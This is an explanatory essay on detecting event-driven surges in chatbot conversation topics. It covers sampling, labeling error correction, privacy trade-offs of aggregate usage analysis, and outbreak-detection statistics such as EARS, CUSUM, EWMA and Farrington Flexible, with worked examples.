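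Hourly figures would help detect an event like the Hawaiian tsunami warning, but they need an hourly baseline, or the system will mistake the usual evening rise in cooking questions for an event. Outsiders can't do this hourly analysis because the public version of the data gives only monthly totals. The public version does have far more geographic detail than Clio originally allowed. Free Systems explains that it covers nearly 1,200 topics by state or similar region.

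### Fixed topics and clusters

The simplest way to get a comparable series is to ask the same question about every sampled conversation, every day. Before the 2024 US election, Tamkin and colleagues used a yes-or-no question to select conversations that related to US politics, voting, democratic participation or the election, "even if only loosely". This was a sensible way to gather conversations for closer study, but it would have the same weakness in measuring a surge as the broad politics category in 2026, where ordinary political talk hid much of the rise in voting questions. An operator also needs to ask a second, narrower question to count conversations about voting.

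Another advantage of a yes-or-no question is that it can name a candidate or a storm without the name appearing in a written summary. But a fixed list of questions covers only the topics someone thought to include, while clustering can find others. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that clustering Claude conversations found subjects including dream interpretation, soccer matches and disaster preparedness. In the months before the 2024 election, Anthropic's staff used clusters to look for risks they hadn't anticipated. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which the company's rules prohibited.

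However, cluster sizes make a poor daily series. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Suppose 180 voting conversations form one cluster on Monday, and the same number on Tuesday split into 100 about registration and 80 about ballot measures. Tracking the largest voting cluster would then show a 44% fall, even though the number of voting conversations hadn't changed. Small clusters are even less stable, because the system may drop them or merge them with others. Because the summaries contain no proper nouns, conversations about two hurricanes a week apart may also end up in the same cluster.

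Each conversation also belongs to only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. If someone asks for help with a work email and then about an evacuation order, the conversation may count only toward email. Using a separate yes-or-no question for each topic would count it under both.

Anthropic therefore recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and clusters for understanding what those categories contain. An operator watching for events can also use clusters to find new entries for the fixed list. When an unfamiliar cluster appears, an analyst can write a question for it and, if the company still holds conversations from earlier weeks, run the question on them to get a baseline. Tracking the share of conversations that fit no listed topic also helps, because a sudden rise may mean the list is missing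 a topic.

A new labeling model can cause a jump in the counts even in a fixed series. Tamkin and colleagues planned to keep moving Clio to the latest Claude models to improve its privacy protections, but a new model may label slightly different conversations as "voting". Running both models on the same conversations for a few weeks would show how much of a jump comes from the change of model.

### When to use counts and when to use shares

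An operator estimating how many people might receive a wrong answer needs the count. The share is usually better for detecting a change in users' interests, because counts rise with the user base. If total use grows by 5% a month, the count for a topic of steady interest will be about 80% higher after a year, and an alarm set on last year's counts will go off constantly.

But a topic's share also depends on how many conversations are about other topics. Anthropic found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. Much of this rise may be because people work less on weekends. If the number of conversations about each personal topic stayed the same and only non-personal conversations fell, each personal topic's share would still rise by about 40%.

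The reverse, where the share falls while the count rises, is more dangerous. Imagine a chatbot with a million conversations on an ordinary day, 3,000 of which involve serious distress. An attack then brings 200,000 extra conversations about the news, and the number involving distress rises to 3,300. The share in distress falls from 0.30% to 0.275%, even though 300 more conversations than usual need a careful answer. Leaving the 200,000 news conversations out of the total gives about 0.33%, which shows the increase.

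A share is easy to mistake for a count when the sample has a fixed size. If an operator samples 250,000 conversations every week regardless of traffic, the number about voting in the sample reflects only their share of traffic. To estimate how many such conversations took place, the operator has to multiply that share by the week's total traffic. A complete record therefore includes each day's total traffic, the sample size, and the number of sampled conversations on each topic.

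### How large a sample has to be

Anthropic's October analysis shows what a sample of 250,000 conversations a week can and can't detect. Assume that all of them came from the US and were spread evenly over the week, which makes about 35,700 a day. A topic with a 0.51% share would then appear about 182 times a day. If $n$ is the number of conversations in the sample and $p$ is the topic's share, the typical random error in the count is

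$$\sqrt{np(1-p)} = \sqrt{35{,}714 \times 0.0051 \times 0.9949} \approx 13$$

Chance alone would leave the count between roughly 155 and 209 on about 19 days out of 20. A tenfold surge would bring it to about 1,820, which would be obvious. A rise of a fifth, the effect Free Systems estimated for a primary, would add only 36, enough to notice on many days but not all. The chance variation will be somewhat larger if some people start several conversations about the same thing.

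The same sample is nearly useless for tracking requests that break the election rules, which made up about 0.002% of conversations. It would contain an average of five a week, and none on about half of all days. Suppose the operator sets an alarm for any week with ten or more. If the true rate never changed, the alarm would go off in about 3% of weeks. If the rate doubled, it would go off in only 54% of weeks.

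A larger sample makes shifts easier to detect, but only if the labels are accurate enough. With five million conversations a week, the expected number would be 100, with a random error of about 10, so a doubling would be obvious. At Clio's 2024 prices, this would cost about $2,400 a week, a small sum for a large company.

### How labeling errors shrink a surge

Suppose a labeler has 90% sensitivity, so it recognizes nine in ten voting conversations, and 99.5% specificity, so it wrongly flags one in 200 of the others. Suppose also that the true share of voting conversations rises from 0.51% in October to 5% on Election Day, close to the figures Anthropic and later Anthropic again reported. For every 100,000 conversations, the labeler would produce the following counts:

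| | October | Election Day |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about voting | 510 | 5,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 459 | 4,500 |
| Wrongly flagged | 497 | 475 |
| Total flagged | 956 | 4,975 |
| Measured share | 0.96% | 4.98% |

The Election Day figure is almost exactly right, because the missed conversations and the wrongly flagged ones nearly cancel out. The October figure is almost twice the true one, because more than half of the flagged conversations have nothing to do with voting. The measured increase is therefore fivefold, when the true increase is nearly tenfold.

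An operator who knows the labeler's error rates can undo this with the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{measured share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For October, the top of the fraction is 0.00956 + 0.995 − 1, or 0.00456, and the bottom is 0.895, which gives 0.51%. The same calculation turns 4.98% back into 5%.

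The correction recovers the size of a surge but doesn't make it easier to detect. It subtracts a constant and rescales the result, which changes the surge and the day-to-day noise by the same factor. The false flags also add noise that no formula can remove. With the daily sample above, the random error in the corrected count is about 21 conversations, compared with 13 for a perfect labeler.

The corrected share also depends heavily on the specificity. If the labeler's real specificity were 99.6% and the operator used 99.5%, the corrected October share would be 0.40% instead of 0.51%. To estimate specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, reviewers would have to check about 20,000 conversations that aren't about voting. Error rates may also change during an event, as people use new names and phrases that the labeler handles badly. If sensitivity fell to 60% on Election Day and the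 operator kept using the old values, the formula would give an estimate of 3.3% when the true share was 5%.

For very rare topics, false flags far outnumber correct ones. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a labeler with 99.5% specificity would wrongly flag about 1,250 while finding five that broke the rules. Anthropic could only have reached a figure as low as 0.002% if its method wrongly flagged fewer than one conversation in 50,000, or if it checked or corrected the flagged ones afterward. A second, stricter review of everything the first labeler flags is the practical way to measure rates this low.

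Anthropic says labeling errors are hard to catch when nobody is allowed to read the conversations. It had the outside researchers test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative writing than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Having authorized staff check a small sample of these conversations would be more reliable, but it would reduce privacy somewhat.

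### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their politics, their illnesses and their despair. A system that picks out those subjects during an election or an epidemic monitors users when their questions are most sensitive, even if the monitoring is automated. Some users may stop asking, which could leave them worse informed and would distort the counts. Tamkin and colleagues accept that some people may find Clio invasive and trust AI assistants less because of it, and they responded by publishing how it works.

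Anthropic protects users' privacy mainly through aggregation. The company says in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that employees who use Clio for research cannot access raw conversations and see only broad patterns. An operator doesn't need to know who asked about voting to tell whether such questions have increased.

There is reasonable evidence that this keeps private information out of the published results. Tamkin and colleagues had a model look for private information at each stage of processing 5,000 conversations. It found some in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the final cluster descriptions. The model was 98% accurate on a deliberately difficult test, so it could have missed a few cases.

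A later test by outsiders provides stronger evidence. Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the clusters in the three outside studies. They couldn't identify anyone, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic's staff had reviewed every cluster description by hand before release, which would be hard to do every day. Plain counts from fixed questions avoid much of this work because they contain no written descriptions to review.

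When conversations are aggregated into counts, a model still reads them, and they remain on the company's servers under its retention policies. For safety work, Tamkin and colleagues explain, Anthropic runs a version of Clio without the minimum cluster sizes, and a small number of authorized staff can trace its results to individual accounts. The company used Clio this way before the 2024 election. This is justified because the company has to find abusive accounts to stop them, but a user who asks about politics during a campaign can't rely on the research version's privacy protections alone.

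Totals can also expose a group without identifying any of its members. A published rise in questions about deportation in one small town would reveal something about the people there, and a rise in questions about abortion might too. Tamkin and colleagues recognize this risk, and Anthropic's current privacy rules treat disclosures about small, identifiable groups as a harm.

Publishing counts daily could also make it easier to identify people. Anthropic considers it impractical to identify people by combining several studies, because each study uses its own random sample and period, but it says it would reconsider if it supported research that followed use over time, as a daily series does. Someone who knew when a particular person was evacuated or arrested could look for a change in a small local count on that date.

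### What small-cell suppression hides

The usual protection against such inferences is to withhold any figure based on too few conversations or users. The minimums vary, and for one Economic Index dataset they are 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a US state, according to a description on Baselight, a data-sharing site. Readers can sometimes work out a hidden figure from the others. In Anthropic's example, if 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, the missing one must show high.

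Suppression interferes most with detecting local events. A state with 1.25% of the US population, roughly Oregon's share, would contribute about 446 of the 35,700 US conversations in the same daily sample, and only two or three of those would concern voting. If the operator hid every figure below 20, the series would be blank on ordinary days and would stay blank during a fivefold surge, to about 11. A tenfold surge would produce a visible count of about 23, but there would be no earlier figures to compare it with.

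Missing values can be ambiguous. In the dataset that Baselight describes, the label "not_classified" covers both data withheld for privacy and data that the system couldn't classify. During a disaster, an outside analyst couldn't tell whether a region had too few conversations to report or the system couldn't classify them.

Combining regions recovers some of the lost information. Ten states of that size would together have about 23 voting conversations a day, give or take five. A tenfold surge in one of them would raise the total to about 43, which is enough to notice, although the operator wouldn't know which state it came from. Combining several days of counts from a single state would show where the surge happened, but the operator would discover it later.

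Another option is to run the detector before suppression. Clio already processes raw conversations in a restricted environment and releases only aggregates. A detector could use the complete local counts there and report only that, for example, voting questions were unusually common in Oregon. The detector would need its own limits, since an alarm about a very small place reveals almost as much as the count.

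Operators could also add a little random noise to each count, so that the published figure would be almost as likely whether or not any one person was included. This mathematical guarantee is called differential privacy. Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to apply to Clio's written descriptions, but it is much easier to apply to plain counts. If each person could change a daily count by at most one, noise of one or two conversations would meaningfully protect a single figure. That noise would be much smaller than the sampling error of 13 in the national voting count, but in a state with two or three such conversations a day, it would be about as large as the count itself. The protection weakens as the operator publishes more figures about the same people, so a daily series covering many topics would need more noise than a single release.

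## Raising an alarm when there is little history

Before 2001, most statistical methods for detecting disease outbreaks needed at least five years of past data, as Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues report in *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data*. Few chatbot operators have data from even one comparable year. For example, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022, three weeks after that year's US midterms, so the 2026 midterms were the first since its launch.

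The usable record is usually much shorter than the life of the product, because the product and its users keep changing as use grows. Changes to the topic list shorten it further. If an operator adds a question about wildfires in July, or rewords one about voting, the data for that question start that day unless the operator can label older conversations. An operator may well enter an election or a hurricane season with two or three weeks of daily figures, too few for the regression baselines that health agencies fit to years of data.

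### The Early Aberration Reporting System

Health agencies have the same problem at large public events. A city that hosts the Olympic Games or a political convention may set up a temporary "drop-in" surveillance system, which has little or no earlier data (Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee, 2008, *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed the *Early Aberration Reporting System* (EARS) to watch for bioterrorism at such events. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, health departments began to use it every day. Researchers have also tried it on data closer to a chatbot's. *FluBreaks* applied it to Google's search-based flu estimates, and *What's unusual in online disease outbreak news?* applied it to daily counts of news reports.

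EARS has three main detectors, C1, C2 and C3, and can start with about a week of data. C1 and C2 measure how far today's figure, $Y(t)$, lies above the mean of seven recent days. The unit is those days' standard deviation, which describes how much the figures usually vary around their mean:

$$C1(t) = \frac{Y(t) - \text{mean of days } t-7 \text{ to } t-1}{\text{standard deviation of the same days}}$$

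$$C2(t) = \frac{Y(t) - \text{mean of days } t-9 \text{ to } t-3}{\text{standard deviation of the same days}}$$

Each raises an alarm when its value exceeds 3. The only difference is that C2 skips two days, which keeps the start of a surge out of its baseline.

C3 adds up the last three days of C2, after subtracting 1 from each and counting anything negative as zero:

$$C3(t) = \sum_{i=t-2}^{t} \max[0,\ C2(i) - 1]$$

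C3 raises an alarm above 2, so three days in a row with a C2 of 1.7 are enough, though none of those days would trigger an alarm from C2. The CDC called the three detectors mild, medium and ultra, from least to most sensitive. But C3's extra sensitivity comes from a looser threshold, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues, in *Initial Evaluation of the Early Aberration Reporting System*, found that C3 had no advantage over C2 once both had the same rate of false alarms.

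### Two detectors with a longer memory

C1 and C2 judge each day separately. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one day to the next. If $\mu$ is the baseline mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, then

$$S(t) = \max\left[0,\ S(t-1) + \frac{Y(t) - \mu}{\sigma} - k\right]$$

The sum starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it passes a limit, $h$. The allowance, $k$, is the amount by which a day must exceed the baseline before it adds to the sum. Operators usually set $k$ to half the rise they want to catch, so an allowance of 0.5 suits a rise of one standard deviation. On ordinary days the allowance lowers the sum toward zero.

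An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) smooths the series instead:

$$Z(t) = \lambda Y(t) + (1-\lambda) Z(t-1)$$

With a weight $\lambda$ of 0.2, today counts for 20% of the average, yesterday for 16%, the day before for about 13%, and so on. The alarm limit is $\mu + L\sigma\sqrt{\lambda/(2-\lambda)}$, where $L$ is commonly around 3. The square root lowers the limit because an average varies less than single days do.

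### A worked example

Suppose an operator counts election conversations per 10,000 each day for 12 days and gets 47, 54, 48, 52, 50, 51, 49, 53, 47, 55, 58 and 62. The first nine days are ordinary, with a share of about 0.5%, and the rise begins on day 10. By day 12 the share is about a quarter above its usual level, which is closer to the estimated effect of a state primary than to the tenfold surge on Election Day.

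The operator uses the mean and standard deviation of days 3 to 9, which are 50 and 2.16, for both the CUSUM and the EWMA. The CUSUM has an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 4, and the EWMA has a weight of 0.2 and an $L$ of 3.

| Day | Conversations per 10,000 | C1 | C2 | C3 | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 2.31 | 2.02 | 1.02 | 1.81 | 50.96 |
| 11 | 58 | 2.65 | 3.24 | 3.26 | 5.02 | 52.37 |
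| 12 | 62 | 2.70 | 5.55 | 7.81 | 10.07 | 54.29 |
| Alarm above | | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 52.16 |

(C3 on day 10 counts days 8 and 9 as zero, because they don't yet have a full baseline.)

Every detector except C1 raises an alarm on day 11. C1 never does, because the rise becomes part of the baseline it uses for comparison. On day 10 the baseline mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 2.16. On day 11 the baseline includes day 10's share of 55, which raises them to 51 and 2.65, and by day 12 they are 51.9 and 3.76. C1 would have raised an alarm on day 12 if the share had passed 63, but it was 62.

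The gap in C2 only postpones this. If the share stayed at 62, C2 would be 4.16 on day 13 and 2.70 on day 14, so the alarm would stop while people were still asking just as many questions. The end of a C2 alarm therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a surge is over. The CUSUM would keep rising as long as its baseline stayed fixed at 50.

The series in this example is steadier than many operators could expect. With a daily sample of 35,700 conversations, the daily volume in Anthropic's October analysis, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 3.7 per 10,000. Reducing that to 2.16 takes more than 100,000 conversations a day. With the smaller sample, a true rise to 58 per 10,000 would be only about two standard deviations, so C2 would probably miss it that day.

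### What each detector is quick or slow to catch

With the same baseline mean of 50 and standard deviation of 2.16, if the share jumps to 58 for one day and then returns to normal, the jump is 3.7 standard deviations, so C2 raises an alarm. The CUSUM reaches only 3.2 and the EWMA only 51.6, so neither raises one.

Suppose the share rises to 53 and stays there. C2 begins at about 1.4 and falls as the new level enters its baseline. The CUSUM gains about 0.9 a day and passes its limit on the fifth day, and the EWMA does so on the sixth. C2 is therefore better suited to a sudden event such as an earthquake, and a CUSUM or an EWMA to interest that builds up slowly through a campaign. They need little enough computation to run side by side, but each one adds its own false alarms.

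Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated an outbreak that took four days to reach three times its normal level. C2 was the method most likely to flag it on the first day (18%), while the EWMA was the most likely to give its first alarm on the fourth (45%). They also found that the EWMA's performance declines more than C2's when each day's figure resembles the one before, as figures for chatbot topics probably do while a news story runs. A few high days in a row are then weaker evidence of a real change than the formula assumes.

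### Setting the threshold with a few days of data

C1 and C2 estimate the mean and standard deviation from only seven days, which makes false alarms more common. If an operator knew the true values, and the daily figures followed a bell curve, chance would push a day past the threshold of three standard deviations about once in 740 days. With seven-day estimates, the false alarm rate rises to about 1.5%, or one day in 65. This happens because the seven days are sometimes unusually alike, so the estimated standard deviation is too small and an ordinary day can look extreme. An operator who tracks 200 topics would get about three false alarms a day, even if the figures for every topic followed a bell curve.

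Real series don't follow a bell curve exactly, so a fixed threshold also gives different false-alarm rates for different topics. Fricker and colleagues adjusted the thresholds for C1, C2 and C3 so that each averaged 100 days between false alarms. The thresholds they needed ranged from 2.7 to 18.2 across 12 kinds of simulated data.

An operator would normally set the threshold by running the detector over a long quiet period. A new system has no such period, but it has many topics whose data can be pooled. Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, pooled data from hundreds of clinics, grouped the series by average daily count, and set each group's threshold at the value that only 1% of its days exceeded. An operator with 200 topics and two weeks of C2 values could do the same with 2,800 topic-days. The method assumes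 that topics of similar size vary in similar ways. If the two weeks include a real event, the threshold will also be a little too high.

A short baseline is a problem for the CUSUM because any error in the estimated mean is added to the sum every day. With seven days of independent data, there is about a one in ten chance that the estimated mean is too low by half a standard deviation or more. An error that large cancels the allowance of 0.5, so the sum drifts up to its limit without any event. Fricker and colleagues used a larger allowance, 0.65, for a seven-day baseline. They suggest starting a new system with these settings and lengthening the baseline as data come in, until it covers about eight weeks and can become a moving window. This is sensible for a chatbot too, provided the product has not changed during those eight weeks.

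Yang, Duan and colleagues (2009) ran EARS on weekly figures from 153 Beijing hospitals in the first winter of a new influenza surveillance system, which began in September 2007 (*Review of an Influenza Surveillance System, Beijing, People's Republic of China*). Laboratory tests put the start of the epidemic in week 49. EARS gave a confirmed warning in week 48 when run on the number of patients with flu-like illness, but only in week 51 when run on their share of all consultations, possibly because other winter illnesses had raised the total. Among small children, the count gave an early warning that may have come from a different virus. Growth in total chatbot conversations can likewise hide a rise in one topic if only its share is tracked, so it is worth running the detector on counts as well.

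### Weekdays, tiny counts and model launches

Chatbot use follows the working week. A personal topic might have a share of 50 per 10,000 on weekdays and 70 at weekends, in line with the weekend rise in personal use that Anthropic reported. Any seven consecutive days would then have a mean of 55.7 and a standard deviation of 9.8, even if nothing else varied. C2 would raise an alarm only if the share reached 85. That is a rise of 21% on a Saturday but 70% on a Tuesday, so it would miss most weekday surges.

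A perfectly regular weekly pattern can't trigger C1 or C2 by itself, because the highest day is at most 2.27 standard deviations above the mean. But a small random rise on the busiest days can be enough, and Tokars and colleagues warn that false alarms are concentrated on those days. To reduce them, they compare weekdays only with weekdays and weekend days only with weekend days. In military clinics, which see few patients at weekends, this cut the average error of the expected count from 4.2 visits to 2.4. It made no useful difference in hospital emergency departments, which are about equally busy all week. This method also takes longer to start, because a new series needs about four weeks to collect seven weekend days.

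Very small counts cause the opposite problem, false alarms. If a topic had no conversations for a week, its standard deviation is zero and C2 can't be calculated. Some systems substitute a minimum of 0.2, but then a single conversation is five standard deviations above the mean. Raising the minimum to 1 means it takes at least four conversations to trigger an alarm. Tokars and colleagues made this change and others, which together raised C2's sensitivity in the clinic data from 40.6% to 82.0% with no increase in alarms.

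C2 can raise false alarms when the requests it tracks are rare. A weekly sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about five requests that break the election rules. If the last week's daily counts were 0, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 and 1, a day with three would set off C2, yet chance alone produces a day with three or more about once every four weeks. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* (Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues, 2008) reports the same problem with a mosquito-borne disease in Western Australia. In July 2001, one reported case followed by four set off every detector tested, although the epidemiologists who reviewed the data saw no outbreak.

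A CUSUM for counts works better on such series because it adds up the conversations directly and doesn't need a standard deviation from seven nearly empty days. To catch a doubling from five conversations a week to ten, the allowance subtracted each day would be about 1.03 conversations. After the doubling, the sum would grow by about 0.4 a day on average, so it would take roughly ten days to reach a limit of 4. That may be too late for an election. Watkins and colleagues used a version that allows for cases arriving in bunches. Bunching is likely in chatbot data too, and counting users instead of conversations removes much of it.

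The launch of a new model can change what people ask and how the labeler classifies the answers. Suppose a launch moves a topic permanently from 50 to 60. C2 raises alarms for three days and then stops, because the new level has entered its baseline. For most of the following week, the baseline mixes old days with new ones, so its standard deviation is far too large. At the worst point, a real surge would have to pass 70 before C2 reacted. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline instead keeps raising alarms until someone resets it.

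Operators know when they launch a model, so they can mark the date and restart the baseline. If an event falls in the same week, its effects are harder to separate from those of the launch. When only some users get the new model at first, operators can compare them with users who still have the old one. An election should raise voting questions in both groups, while an effect of the launch should appear only among users with the new model. The number of topics that shift also helps identify the cause, since a launch may change dozens of unrelated topics on the same day and a flood is unlikely to.

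### Topics nobody listed

All these detectors need a time series for each topic, so someone must have thought of the topic beforehand. Running C2 on the share of conversations that fit no listed topic is an easy precaution, but it only detects large events. If 8% of conversations are unlisted, a daily sample of 35,700 contains about 2,860 of them, with a random error of about 51. A new subject that accounts for 0.1% of all conversations would add about 36, which is less than the random error.

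Those 36 conversations are much easier to see once a clustering system has grouped them. But clusters change from one run to the next, so a cluster that looks new may only be an old one divided differently. An operator can avoid this by keeping last week's cluster centers, assigning today's conversations to them, and counting those that lie unusually far from every center. C2 or a CUSUM can then monitor this daily count. An analyst still has to read descriptions of the distant conversations to learn what they have in common.

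ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, starts from the news instead. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Events to Trending*, explain that methods built for search engines look for sudden jumps in similar queries, and that chatbot users phrase their questions too differently for this to work well. About 0.5% of queries to the company's chatbot concern current news events, and an event that has just happened has no history. Their system therefore compares each query with a database of events:

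1. A language model extracts the title, time and facts from news articles, and the system merges articles about the same event.
2. A score picks out the important events. It rises with the estimated influence of the event and the number of articles, and includes a bonus for recency that halves every six hours.
3. A language model writes questions and statements that users might type about each event, and a second pass removes inaccurate ones. They expire seven days after the last update to the event.
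4. When a user writes something, the system condenses the last three turns into one query and finds the closest of these prepared queries by comparing embeddings.
5. If the match is close enough, a second model reads the user's messages together with the facts of the event and decides whether the user is asking about it.

Matching questions to events is meant to improve the chatbot's answers by letting it use facts about the event. An operator could also count the matches for each event by day or hour, starting with the first question, even if nobody had listed the topic by hand.

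The reported F1 score of 0.91 covers only the model in the last step, which ByteDance tested on 2,000 pairs that had already passed the embedding search. F1 combines precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity), which were 0.92 and 0.90. In a separate test, the embedding search had a recall of 0.83. If both recall figures held in live use, the whole system would find about 75% of the queries it should. The live version accepts weaker matches in the search, so it probably finds more, but Wang and colleagues don't measure its recall directly. They report that 93% of the queries it flagged in live use were correct, which is very high for something that makes up half a percent of traffic, and good enough for counting.

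The larger weakness is the dependence on news. A flood that only a local paper covers may never score high enough to enter the database. A rumor about closed polling places can spread through group chats for hours before any outlet mentions it. Clusters can reveal both because they are built from the conversations themselves, so the two methods complement each other.

### Measuring the whole distribution

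It is also possible to dispense with topics altogether and ask whether today's prompts, taken together, differ from last month's. MAUVE, a measure that researchers originally designed to compare machine-written text with human text, can do this. It converts each prompt into an embedding and sorts the embeddings into bins, which gives one distribution for the old prompts, $P$, and one for the new, $Q$. It then forms a series of mixtures,

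$$R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q,$$

and calculates how far $P$ and $Q$ each diverge from every mixture. The results trace a curve, and the area under it is the score. A score of 1 means that the two distributions are the same, and a score near 0 means that they hardly overlap.

MAUVE is a poor alarm for events because even a dramatic surge involves a small part of all conversations. If voting questions had their own bin and rose from 0.5% to 5% while everything else stayed in proportion, the score would fall from 1 to about 0.99 with the measure's usual settings. Two random samples of 1,000 prompts from the same collection already score only about 0.96, so the largest election surge on record for Claude would be indistinguishable from sampling noise. Checking each conversation with a single yes-or-no question about voting would reveal the surge within a day.

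Whole-distribution measures are more useful for slow changes, and the largest study of these is Seegmiller and Preum (2026), *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. Their framework, LENS, uses English prompts from WildChat, which people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. In each of 192 settings, they tested a model on prompts from a later period, a different group of users or a different place than the prompts it had learned from. The average MAUVE score was 0.54 across time, 0.61 across user groups and 0.05 across places.

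Seegmiller and Preum took three small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and tuned copies of each on different sets of prompts. They then compared each copy's responses with those of a copy trained on prompts like the ones in the test, using GPT-4o to judge which response was better. The study's main result is that the copy with mismatched training lost 73% of these comparisons on average. This figure measures how often its responses were judged worse, not how much quality dropped, since a loss may mean a slightly worse answer or a useless one.

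The average also combines very different results. Models tuned on older prompts did modestly worse than models whose training included newer ones, losing 44% of contests, winning 37% and tying the rest. Models tuned on prompts from different user groups or places lost about 88% and won only 1% or 2%. Part of this difference comes from the design, because the two models in each time comparison learned largely from the same earlier months, while those in the other comparisons learned from entirely different people. Frequent users also tended to resend the same template with small changes, so some of the winning models may have been trained on near-copies of the test prompts.

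None of this evidence comes from an election or a disaster, and a large model with web search may cope much better than a small one tuned on 10,000 prompts. User groups differed less than time periods did on MAUVE, yet the losses across user groups were twice as high, so MAUVE can't replace checking the answers. If the contrast holds for larger models, an event that brings in new kinds of users could do more harm than one that gives existing users something new to ask. An operator can watch for this by running the same detectors used for topics on the daily share of conversations from first-time users.

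## Forecasting a surge that is expected

On Election Day, C2, a CUSUM and an EWMA will all raise an alarm. If election questions jumped overnight from 50 to 500 per 10,000 conversations, roughly the rise Anthropic found between October and November 3, 2026, the C2 statistic would reach about 120, against a threshold of 3. The alarm would be correct, but it would give the operator no new information because the election date was known in advance.

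The operator also couldn't tell a normal election from one that had gone wrong. Suppose a false rumor that polling places are closing early pushes the share to 680. C2 would then be about 170, but the formula doesn't show whether an ordinary election should produce 120 or 170. The operator needs a forecast of the surge itself. It can then watch the excess, the part of the observed share above the forecast, and check whether the mix of questions has changed.

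Health agencies have a similar problem with influenza and hay fever, which return every year. They use regression to estimate the expected count from things they know in advance, such as the weekday and the season.

### Farrington Flexible

Public Health England, UKHSA's predecessor, used Farrington Flexible to pick out unusual infections from weekly laboratory reports. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, report that the agency adopted it in place of an older version with about twice the rate of false alarms. It works in five steps:

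1. The model fits a general level, a trend and a seasonal pattern to past counts, usually from the last five years. It divides the year into ten periods, one of seven weeks around the current date and nine of five weeks each, and gives each period its own level.
2. It estimates how much the counts vary. If only chance were at work, the variance of a count would equal its mean. Real counts usually vary more, so the model multiplies the mean by a factor, $\phi$, that it estimates from the data.
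3. It gives less weight to past weeks far above the fit, which were probably outbreaks. If a week's standardized distance from the fit, $s$, exceeds 2.58, its weight shrinks in proportion to $1/s^2$, so a week at 5 counts for a twenty-fifth as much as an ordinary one. The model then fits everything again.
4. It predicts the current week's count and sets an upper limit that an ordinary week would rarely exceed, typically 0.5% of the time.
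5. It calculates an exceedance score, $X$, and raises an alarm if the score is 1 or more.

With $\theta$ for the general level, $\beta$ for the trend and $\delta$ for the season, the expected count $\mu$ in week $t$ and the score are

$$\log \mu_t = \theta + \beta t + \delta_{\text{season}(t)} \qquad\qquad X = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{expected}}$$

Because of the logarithm, the effects multiply, so a season might add 30% to the count whatever the count's usual level. The score puts every series on the same scale, with 0 for a count exactly as expected and 1 for a count at the limit. Public Health England could therefore rank hundreds of organisms by score and give its epidemiologists a shortlist.

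Several of these choices need changing for a chatbot. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014) describes software that leaves out the latest 26 weeks by default, so that an outbreak already under way can't raise the baseline it is compared against. For an election on November 3, that would discard everything since early May, including most of the year's primaries. A gap of two or three weeks would suit a fast-changing product better.

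The seasonal levels are also of little use at first. With less than two years of data, the model can't distinguish a topic that is growing from one that rises every year between spring and autumn. An operator with so little data should leave the seasonal levels out and accept that some seasonal changes will look like events.

Farrington Flexible is also designed for weekly data. Noufaily and colleagues used seven-day moving totals to run it on daily counts. If a daily count of 500 follows six daily counts of 50, the seven-day average is only 114, so most of an Election Day surge would disappear. Adding a term for each weekday would account for the weekly pattern without this smoothing.

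### RAMMIE

Public Health England developed RAMMIE, short for "rising activity, multilevel mixed effects, indicator emphasis", for daily data. According to *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service*, it analyzed more than 12,000 series a day. Its model for one series is

$$\log \mu_t = \log N_t + \text{weekday} + \text{month} + \text{public holiday}$$

RAMMIE assumes that counts follow a negative binomial distribution, which lets them vary more than they would by chance alone, as $\phi$ does in Farrington Flexible. It raises an alarm when a count is more than three standard deviations higher than expected, unless the numbers are very small. The full version models local, regional and national counts together.

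The term $N_t$, called the offset, adjusts for how much of the population the data cover. If half the clinics fail to report one day, the expected count should halve. In *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems*, the offset is either the number of registered patients or the day's total activity, depending on the data source. A chatbot operator can use the day's total conversations. If a topic normally makes up 0.5% of conversations, the expected count before adjusting for the weekday is 5,000 on a day with a million conversations and 3,000 on a day with 600,000.

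RAMMIE has no trend term, and Noufaily and colleagues found that this caused many more false alarms in at least one growing series. They recommend adding a trend term. A chatbot operator should also include one, since even a topic's share of conversations can drift for months as the user base changes.

RAMMIE also compares each day with two periods. For example, *Retrospective observational study of emergency department syndromic surveillance data*, which covers air pollution in London and Paris in 2014, used one threshold based on the previous two years and another based on the previous two weeks. During a campaign that builds slowly, the number of election questions might exceed the two-year threshold every day but exceed the two-week threshold only when it jumps. That helps an operator notice something new in October, but the number would still exceed both thresholds on Election Day.

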